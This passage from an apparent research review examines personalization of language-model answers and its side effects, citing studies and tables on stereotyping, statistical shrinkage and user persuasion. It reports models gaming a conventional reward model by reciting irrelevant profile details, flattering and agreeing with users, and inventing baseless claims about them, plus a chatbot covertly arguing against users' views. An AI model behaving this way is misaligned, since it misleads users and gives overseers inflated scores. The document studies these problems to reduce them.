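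Survey respondents were also asked to place themselves, while the models were asked to place a party. A party's official positions may well be more extreme than those of its average supporter, so some of what was measured as exaggeration could be accurate. This matters less when comparing the models' predictions with people's, because the respondents who made predictions were placing the same parties.

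If a model already exaggerates a group's views, a contrast method amplifies the exaggeration. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, with the population at 4. A model with a γ of 0.5 places Republicans at 6. Applying a contrast weight of 1 doubles the distance between that estimate and the population average, which gives 8 and is off the scale. A user who mentions only that they vote Republican could get answers written for someone more extreme than any real respondent.

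Simple instructions can reduce some exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues compared how distinctive a model's most distinctive answer was with how common that answer is in the group. For GPT-4 on political issues, this measure was 115, against 18 in the survey data. It fell to 27 when the prompt included an explanation of the bias, to 33 when the model had to give reasons, and to 25 when the model revised its first answer in light of the explanation. But explaining the bias to Llama 3 8B raised its score from 11, already below the survey figure, to 17.

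### Answers that recite the user's profile

An answer can also overshoot by mentioning the user's details too often. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) document this in ordinary personalization in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The model learned to raise its score by mentioning the user's profile, whether or not the details were relevant.

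In one of their examples, a user asks for hotel restaurants with healthy, light meals and a high-tech atmosphere during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The reply includes several personal touches that don't help the user choose a restaurant. It addresses the user by name, mentions their job and their Tesla Model Y, and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors they work on. It ends by saying that it has taken the user's background and habits into account.

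Zhu and colleagues replaced the single score with a reward model that first writes a critique, then rates the answer separately for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The reward model is instructed to treat mechanical or irrelevant use of the profile as a fault. In the last version, the assistant also revised its answers in response to the critiques during training. The win rate below compares the assistant's answers with GPT-4o's, and is adjusted for length because automatic judges tend to favour longer answers.

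| Training | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Reward model with critiques | 59.5% | 409 |
| Reward model with critiques, plus revisions | 64.1% | 447 |

Answers less than half as long did better, so much of the extra text was probably padding. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested 14-billion-parameter versions of both reward models on picking the better of two personalized answers. The conventional model was right 78.7% of the time and the one with critiques 80.6%. The conventional model's weakness became serious only when an assistant was trained to score well with it and learned to give answers it overrated.

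A contrast objective could encourage such references. A sentence about the user's Tesla is very unlikely in an answer written without their profile, so it has a high ratio and gets a large reward.

The MIPO-trained model's explanation of why a speaker longed for a salad, mentioned earlier, shows signs of this. Its headings include "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters", which almost repeat the wording of the user's request. This is one example, and Nam and colleagues didn't measure how often their models copied users' descriptions.

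Because of the 1/s limit, the pure objective requires little personalization. The reward can't exceed log(1/s), and an answer earns that maximum whenever no other kind of user could have received it. If a user's name is unique, greeting them by name is enough to earn the full reward, even if nothing else in the answer is tailored to them.

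## How well a user's difference can be measured

The overshoot formulas treat the user's preferences as known. A real assistant has to estimate them from a few choices, ratings or messages. Chance variation in that record looks just like individual taste, so a contrast objective amplifies both. C-BPO's trouble with short histories is direct evidence of this problem. Most other evidence comes from statistics and from studies of ordinary personalization.

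### Four ratings and a lot of noise

Suppose users' true preferences for directness vary around the population baseline with a variance of 1. A single rating also depends on the user's mood and the topic, which adds noise with a variance of 4. Averaging four ratings cuts the noise variance to 4 / 4 = 1, so noise still accounts for half the variance in users' measured deviations from the baseline.

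The assistant can multiply the measured deviation by some number c before using it. The expected squared error, which is the average squared distance from the user's true deviation, is then

expected error = (1 − c)² × variance of tastes + c² × noise variance

Using the measured deviation unadjusted (c = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the user's four ratings (c = 0). The error is lowest when c equals the variance of tastes divided by the sum of the two variances. Here c is 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.5. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average "shrinkage". Doubling the measured deviation (c = 2) raises the error to 5.

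| Ratings | User ignored | Raw deviation | Shrunken | Raw, doubled | Shrunken, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1 |

Doubling a user's difference corresponds to a contrast weight, w, of 1. Amplification multiplies the noise variance by (1 + w)², so it harms users with little data most. Even with perfect data, doubling would leave an error of 1, because the assistant would aim twice as far from the baseline as the user wants.

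The last column shows the error when the assistant shrinks the estimate properly and then doubles it. The error is 1 however much data there is, the same as if the assistant had treated the user as average. Amplifying a properly shrunken estimate is better than treating the user as average when w is below 1, and worse when w is above 1.

By this measure, the best contrast weight for a well-shrunken estimate is 0. Yet a little amplification helped in several of the earlier experiments, where models seemed to underuse information about the user by shrinking their estimates too much. If the best c is 0.5 and a model in effect uses 0.25, a contrast weight of 1 corrects the mistake. The right weight would depend on how much the model underuses information about the user, which may differ between a user with four ratings and one with 400.

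The comparison group also adds noise. If the baseline is the average of one rating from each of four other people, its variance is (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25. This raises the error of the raw deviation from 1 to 2.25 and the error of the doubled deviation from 5 to 10. DPL compares each past review with four others, so some of the differences it lists probably reflect those four people more than the user.

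### Shrinkage and the exceptional user

The best c depends on how much tastes vary, which an assistant may not know. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that shrinkage can work without that knowledge. They considered p quantities, each measured once with a noise variance of 1, and multiplied every measurement by

1 − (p − 2) / sum of the squared measurements

With three or more quantities, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. If the true values are all zero, the expected total is 2 instead of p, the number of quantities. With only one or two quantities, no estimator can beat the raw measurements in this way.

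*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) illustrates a formula that shrinks each estimate toward the group average, using 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. After 45 attempts each, the players had batting averages (the share of attempts that produced a hit) from 0.156 to 0.400, with a mean of 0.265. The formula kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the mean. Its predictions for the rest of the season had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw averages. Predicting 0.265 for every player would also have been far better than using the raw averages, according to *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025).

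Shrinkage predicted 0.294 for Roberto Clemente, the player who had hit 0.400, and he went on to hit 0.346. Doubling his raw deviation would have predicted 0.535. But baseball fans already knew that Clemente was unusually good, and the formula pulled his estimate toward those of less talented players. A low total error can hide poor estimates for people who really are exceptional, which Efron calls the "Clemente problem."

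In the four-ratings example, shrinkage also does worse for a user whose true taste is 3 units from the baseline, with an expected error of 2.5 against 1 for the raw deviation. If tastes follow a bell curve, the raw deviation is better for about 8% of users, those furthest from the average.

This argument supports shrinking such users' measured deviations less, but not amplifying them. Doubling the raw deviation gives the same user an error of 13, while ignoring it gives 9. Doubling a noisy raw deviation is worse than ignoring it whatever the user's taste, because doubling misses by just as much on average and adds noise.

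Efron and his colleague Carl Morris proposed estimators that limit how far shrinkage can move any one person's estimate. The general idea is to rely less on the group when there is reason to think someone is exceptional. An explicit request would give an assistant good reason to think so, since a user who asks for puns in every answer has provided better evidence than four ratings could.

### Individual terms that added nothing

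Shrinkage can help only if the data contain some individual signal. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with Reward Basis Decomposition, their reward model with separate population and individual terms. They fitted both kinds of term at once, using an existing reward model's internal representation of each answer. A penalty on large individual terms acted as shrinkage.

In a test on the Community Alignment dataset, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, a model that combined a population term shared by everyone with a separate term for each person predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the existing reward model. All of that gain came from the population term. Setting every individual term to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, plus or minus 0.19, which is indistinguishable from no change.

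Eldagla and colleagues also removed the penalty, because too strong a penalty could have hidden real differences. The individual terms still added nothing. They also didn't help for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per user, preferences fitted to a random other user predicted a person's choices about as well as preferences fitted to that person.

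The researchers then froze the shared parts of the model and fitted an individual term for each of 60 new users.

| Comparisons per new user | Population term only | With individual term | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

The loss with five comparisons is within the margin of error. Still, there was a loss every time, and it was larger with less data, as one would expect if the individual terms were fitting noise.

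A result like this could also mean the method cannot detect individual differences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes. In one test, a single set of preferences for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own fitted preferences predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in the real PRISM data, so that half the users favored a quality and half disliked it. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, with only 15 comparisons per user.

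The method can find a strong difference in a small amount of data. But two groups with opposite preferences are much easier to detect than many slight individual differences. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own preferences. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences that the model represents differently.

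The representation may also lack the features that distinguish users. It came from a reward model trained on many people's pooled choices, and Barreto and colleagues found that pooling can leave a model without those features. Finding the planted preference doesn't rule this out, because that preference was already part of the representation.

The population baseline also transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Population preferences fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for preferences fitted to Community Alignment itself. In a contrast method, an error in the baseline shifts every user's deviation.

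### Evidence that personal rewards can work

Other researchers do report gains. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces VRF, which represents each user's tastes as a bell curve instead of a single point, with a wider curve for users whose choices are few or inconsistent. VRF matches this curve against a set of preference styles shared by all users. In training, it gives less weight to comparisons on which the user's likely styles disagree.

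The table shows how often VRF and three older methods for personal rewards predicted which answer a user preferred, averaged over users seen in training and new users. TL;DR is a dataset of choices between summaries.

| Reward model | PRISM | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 60.1% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 59.2% | 57.7% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
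| VRF | 61.8% | 62.9% | 95.3% |

VRF's clearest gain is on PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated from existing reward models and probably have more regular tastes than real people. On PRISM, whose users are real, VRF gained 1.7 points, and the older methods did about as well as a single shared model. When VRF was trained the standard way, without accounting for uncertainty, its accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below the shared model's. This fits the case for shrinkage, since personal rewards helped only when the method discounted uncertain evidence.

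New users' choices are harder to predict. PReF, another older method, predicted 94.4% of choices in PersonalLLM for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new users. The shared model predicted 90.5% for new users.

Some of the larger gains reported in earlier work were not real. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, and LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their reported results.

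VRF and Reward Basis Decomposition don't necessarily contradict each other. VRF retrains the whole language model that its reward is built on, so it may learn features that distinguish users, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition keeps its language model fixed. The gain on real users is small either way.

### What users have to disagree about

More data per person doesn't help if the people in a dataset differ in the wrong ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for a model to learn personalization quickly. Kang assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of features, with different weights for each user, and that the model has to learn the features from everyone's choices. The condition is that the users' weights cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change someone's best answer.

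Suppose all users care three times as much about accuracy as about wordplay. A model can learn from their choices how good an answer is on that mixture, but not how much each quality contributed. The model could separate the two if a few users weighted them differently. A difference between users doesn't matter if it never changes which answer is best.

Kang measures error as regret, the reward lost by not giving each user their best answer. When the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has limited total regret, however long it runs. When the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any learner in a broad class.

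These results hold in the long run for a fixed set of users, and they assume that each user's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin. An estimate based on five comparisons may still be poor. But the results do mean that a company can't make up for a uniform user base just by collecting more of the same choices.

### Filling the gaps with invented details

Language models can write a personalized answer even when they don't know enough about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured what models use in place of the missing information. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about each of 150 fictional people, such as a job, a hobby and an incident with a cat. The model then performs six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing their apartment.

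A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified every claim about the person as restating a known fact, following from one by a single common-sense step, relying on a stereotype, or having no basis. Sun and colleagues counted stereotyped and baseless claims as unsupported. A human checker reviewed a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the model 95% of the time about whether a claim was unsupported.

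All 12 models made many such claims, from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of claims had no basis and another 10.5% were stereotypes. The task made a large difference:

| Task | No basis | Stereotype | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the apartment | 38.0% | 19.8% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 40.4% | 7.8% | 48.2% |
| Name the main source of stress | 30.7% | 9.1% | 39.8% |
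| Plan a weekend | 28.5% | 10.2% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 24.0% | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 18.3% | 8.8% | 27.0% |

Some of these tasks practically require invention, since nobody can describe an apartment from three facts about its owner, so the rates would probably be lower for everyday requests. The rates also measure how readily models guess, not how often they are wrong, because unsupported claims can happen to be true. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer about each person, the judge found fault with fewer than 5% of the inferences, so the models could be careful about evidence but often weren't when writing for someone.

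A model's guesses about a user may also become part of the user's profile. In a small pilot with two fictional people, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the person contradicted it. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, which partly explains the growth.

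If a model invents a detail because of a user's description, that detail is more likely with the description than without it. A contrast objective would strengthen the detail as part of what makes the user different, because the calculation can't distinguish a taste the user has from one the model made up.

### A group's average in place of a person

A model that knows only someone's age, education and occupation can also base its guesses on the typical member of that group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asking the models to predict each person's answers to 55 questions about values.

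The profile made five models' predictions more accurate. The correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B. The predictions also moved toward group averages. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest share, at 83.2%. Using a random member of the same group to predict each person's answers would give about 50%.

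Part of this pull toward the group is statistically sound. If a model has no information about someone except their group, predicting the group average gives the lowest squared error, and a model that always did so would score 100% on this measure. But other results indicate stereotyping. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, as the stereotype formula describes. With Qwen2.5 7B, profiles made predictions less accurate while still moving them toward the group for 69.4% of people.

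Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the pull toward the group for every model. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but its accuracy also fell, to between 0.539 and 0.574, lower than when it had no information about the person. Its predictions became less typical of the group but no closer to the individual. GPT-5 had written these conversations from the survey profiles, so many of their personal details were probably invented. In tests with 80 real conversations, predictions from three of four models also moved away from group averages, but Zhong and colleagues did not report whether those predictions were more accurate.

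For contrast methods, it helps to split the deviation once more:

user's deviation = (group average − population baseline) + (user − group average)

A demographic profile mainly shows how a user's group differs from everyone else. Amplifying the model's estimate then makes the answer more typical of the group, even when the user differs from the group in the opposite direction. For example, a retired accountant who loves experimental theatre may get even more advice about golf.

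### What people thought of personalized answers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied the whole personalization process using real chatbot conversations and human judges. The first step was to extract lasting facts about the user. Annotators doubted many of these, and more than half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralizations. For example, one model concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French, and another inferred from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience.

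This problem looks fairly easy to reduce. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag weak claims, then had the original model revise them. In a test of 250 claims, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

The next step was to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each of three annotators considered about 20% of them relevant, while the language models chose 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so comparing several models would not have revealed the mistake. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After training on human judgments, it chose to leave a basic definition unchanged. The share of its choices that most annotators also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

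For the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the facts that people had judged relevant. Annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only slightly above 3, and those from two open models averaged below 3. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers and agreed with one another only moderately. The users themselves might have valued some of these answers more.

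Automatic judges rated personalized answers higher than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a user's attributes with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while people were almost indifferent to such phrases. Among the five models, those that used these phrases most when writing also tended to favor them most when judging. Even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with people's, which is a reason for caution about evaluations that rely on model judges, such as MIPO's.

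## Whether personalized assistants agree too much and narrow what users see

The evidence on agreement and narrowing comes from ordinary personalization. Researchers give a model a user's profile or past conversations, then compare its answers with those it gives without that information. None of the experiments below used a contrast objective, but they measure the same kind of difference that Context Steering and MIPO amplify. If a profile makes a model more flattering, these methods amplify the flattery too.

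### Three side effects of a profile

The broadest test is PRISK, a benchmark that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They tested 13 models under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. Each profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories are invented conversations on related subjects, and they contain nothing that helps answer the question.

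One of the three problems the benchmark tests for is irrelevant personalization, which means bringing up the user's details where they don't belong. The models answered factual questions whose answers are the same for everyone, and a judge model scored how well each answer avoided needless references to the user. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared GDP to the way "crime statistics measure a city's safety". Gemini 2.5 Pro began a definition of liquidity with condolences for a grandparent's death, because the user's details mentioned an inheritance.

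Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have helped. Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas and pooled the suggestions into a list of roughly 20 options per request. A language model marked which options would be useful to each persona. An assistant's score is the share of those useful options it recommended.

To measure sycophancy, a judge scored how far an answer moved from a general answer toward what the user would like to hear. Some questions came from Reddit users whom other readers considered in the wrong. Others asked for a neutral assessment of something the user's profile recorded a preference about.

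All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table averages them over the 13 models.

| Measure | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options recommended | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues report average falls of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percentage points from the first column to the last. The profile caused most of the decline, and adding memories to it changed little. Results on irrelevant details varied widely between models, from 96.5 for GPT-5.4-mini with both kinds of information to 15.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy fell much less, with a profile lowering it by at most 4.3% on standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

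The narrowing score is harder to interpret than the other two. In one of the published examples, all 13 options for a request counted as useful to each of the five personas shown. An adviser who picked the best four for each person would score 31%, the same as one who picked four at random. More worryingly, the useful options that models left out varied with the persona's gender, age and physical health, which suggests stereotyping rather than careful selection.

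The measure of sycophancy is also ambiguous, because the judge counts any drift toward the user's preference. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of answers flipped to the opposite side. That would be good if the user wanted a film recommendation, but bad if they wanted an assessment of evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that some of these changes may be desirable, and their annotators' ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to the scores. Six annotators also checked 102 of the automatic judgments and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, but they were reviewing the judge's reasons rather than scoring the answers independently.

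The researchers told models to consider whether they needed the user's information before answering, but this worked for only one of the three problems. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. But GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, and its score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 20.3 to 48.0. A model can stop mentioning that a user was a police officer and still base its advice on that fact.

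### Agreement and mirroring with real chat histories

PRISK's memories and many of its users are invented, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and measured agreement sycophancy, which means reassuring users that they are right, and perspective sycophancy, which means presenting a subject from the user's point of view, even without endorsing anything they said.

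Jain and colleagues measured agreement by adapting ten Reddit posts about everyday conflicts in which readers had blamed the poster. Each adapted post ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person asking was at fault in any way. The table shows how often that happened without context, then the estimated change in percentage points when the model had a user's full chat history or a summary of it, called a memory profile.

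| Model | No context | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |

In three models, the summary had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized, even though the conversations contained the same information and more. The prompt that included the summary also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user.

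Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. How well a model inferred the user's personality made no clear difference to agreement.

Mirroring, by contrast, increased only when the model could work out the person's politics from their chat history. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with a participant's chat history and once without. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no clear difference. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model understood the participant's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all.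 GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

An assistant can therefore reassure a user it knows little about, but it needs to know more to mirror them. Better memory should make mirroring more common, even if developers reduce flattery.

Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that maximizing personalization with today's methods "will almost inevitably induce sycophantic behavior", because those methods reward user satisfaction. Jain and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 show that giving a model a profile doesn't inevitably make it more agreeable. But they did not train any model on users' reactions, so their results don't refute the argument about training.

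### When personalization makes a model more independent

Personalization can also make a model more willing to challenge the user, as Kelley and Riedl (2026) show in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly generated personas, with traits such as age, education and personality. A judge model then compared answers written with and without the persona and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If the persona made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized answer 50% of the time.

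| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Personalized answers were warmer and more tentative in both settings. But when people asked for advice, models that knew something about them were much more likely to question how they had described the problem. Kelley and Riedl attribute this to personal details giving an adviser grounds for a diagnosis. They may have strengthened the effect by reducing each request to its central question, which left a model without a persona little information to dispute the user's account with.

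In debates, personalization had the opposite effect. A model first argued for a position, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The reply written with a persona was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. In the one model tested for this, demographic details alone produced the effect, but neutral text with no personal relevance did not. The 70.4% figure measures how often the personalized reply was more open, not by how much.

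Kelley and Riedl had two copies of Qwen3 235B debate for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other attacking it. The defender did not change sides significantly more often when it knew the attacker's persona. But it did give way more often when the attacker built its arguments around personal experience, or when the attacker pressed for something it wanted immediately and the defender was supposed to protect its long-term goal.

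The two studies appear to conflict on whether personalization changes how models assign blame. Both used Reddit conflicts in which readers had faulted the person asking. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile could make models far less likely to mention any fault, whereas Kelley and Riedl found no systematic change in how models assigned responsibility. The studies used different models and different instructions. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize in the memory prompt, while Kelley and Riedl added the persona without saying how to use it. If the instructions explain the different results, a developer could remove much of the flattery while keeping the same facts about a user. A contrast objective would work against this because it rewards a model for visibly using the user's description.

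### Flattery without distinctiveness

Agreeing with someone is different from amplifying what is unusual about them. If a user says that dogs make good companions, which most people believe, an assistant that praises this as a rare insight flatters them without making its answers distinctive. An assistant that only exaggerates a user's taste for puns makes its answers distinctive even though it doesn't flatter the user.

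Models flatter nearly everyone, so much of their sycophancy doesn't depend on who the user is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and repeated them with 20 personas. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the personas received a sycophantic answer, and for only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did.

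Whether a contrast objective would amplify this general flattery depends on its baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of answers without context and in about 75% with a memory profile. If the baseline is the model's answer without a profile, as in Context Steering, the extra reassurance counts as part of what makes the user different, and applying the tilted distribution with w = 1 raises the rate from 75% to 95%. If the baseline is the average answer to other users with profiles, who also receive reassurance 75% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the rate stays at 75%.

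This gives developers a reason to compare users with one another instead of with an anonymous user. MIPO can do either, but when Nam and colleagues tested one small model, using rejected answers written without a user description led to much better scores than using ones written for a random user. So the version that scores better on a benchmark may be the one that amplifies flattery.

Comparing users with one another offers less protection against mirroring. Suppose an assistant supports an opinion in 75% of its replies to people who hold it and in 25% of its replies to everyone else. If 80% of users hold the opinion, a contrast weight of 1 raises support in replies to those users from 75% to 83%. If only 5% hold it, support rises to 96%, so people with rare opinions would hear almost no disagreement.

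### What agreeable chatbots do to opinions

An assistant that agrees more doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested this with 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side to take and an extroverted or introverted personality. The model did not adapt to the participant, so whether the two agreed was a matter of chance.

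Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The correlations between people's opinions and these ratings were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Matching the model's personality to the participant's did not improve the ratings, and introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did.

Opinions changed more after a conversation with a model that disagreed, even though these were not the models people found most persuasive. Only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move explains little of this difference. Chance may explain more, because people who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. In this design, that would look like persuasion by the opposing side. Every participant talked to a model that took a position, so the study had no neutral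 group in which to measure this drift.

Experiments with more actively agreeable chatbots did find that attitudes became more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, one told to question them, or one given no special instructions. The others chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment moved to abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added models from other companies.

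Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while the challenging chatbots reduced both. Participants preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. Users' complaints about bias would therefore be a poor way to detect chatbots that agree too much.

The third experiment separated information from validation by having some chatbots give facts that supported one side and others only express approval or disapproval. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation drove people's enjoyment. This suggests that the choice of facts, which is closer to the mirroring in Jain and colleagues' study, is a greater danger to political opinions than the warmth Kelley and Riedl measured. But Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take the user's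 side, so their results show what strong agreement can do, not how much agreement an ordinary profile produces.

Validation can still do harm in other areas. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

Contradicting partisan expectations may reduce political hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with them, or one from the opposing party agreed with them. A contrast method given only someone's party would tend to confirm those expectations, because it makes answers more typical of that party.

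### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a chosen subject. In ordinary use, that subject may hardly come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

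| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert effect was tiny partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of people still never encountered the subject. If those people's opinions did not change, the average shift among the rest was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Even these people saw the arguments only as brief remarks in a handful of conversations.

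A second test suggests that covert slant can change attitudes when people do discuss the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The 21-point shift was measured immediately after the open conversation, so some of it might also have faded.

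The experiment is only indirect evidence about echo chambers, because the chatbot argued against what people already believed. An assistant that reinforces a user's views has more opportunities than that chatbot did, because it can agree about whatever the user brings up and doesn't have to steer the conversation toward one policy. On politics, those opportunities are still limited because people rarely raise the subject. People ask chatbots for personal advice much more often, and an assistant can side with them when they ask who was right.

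## What happens when users' reactions feed back into their profiles

An assistant with a memory can learn from opinions it has helped to form. It answers based on its estimate of what a user wants. The answer may change the user a little, and the assistant then uses the user's reaction to update its estimate. Over many conversations, these small changes could add up to a large one.

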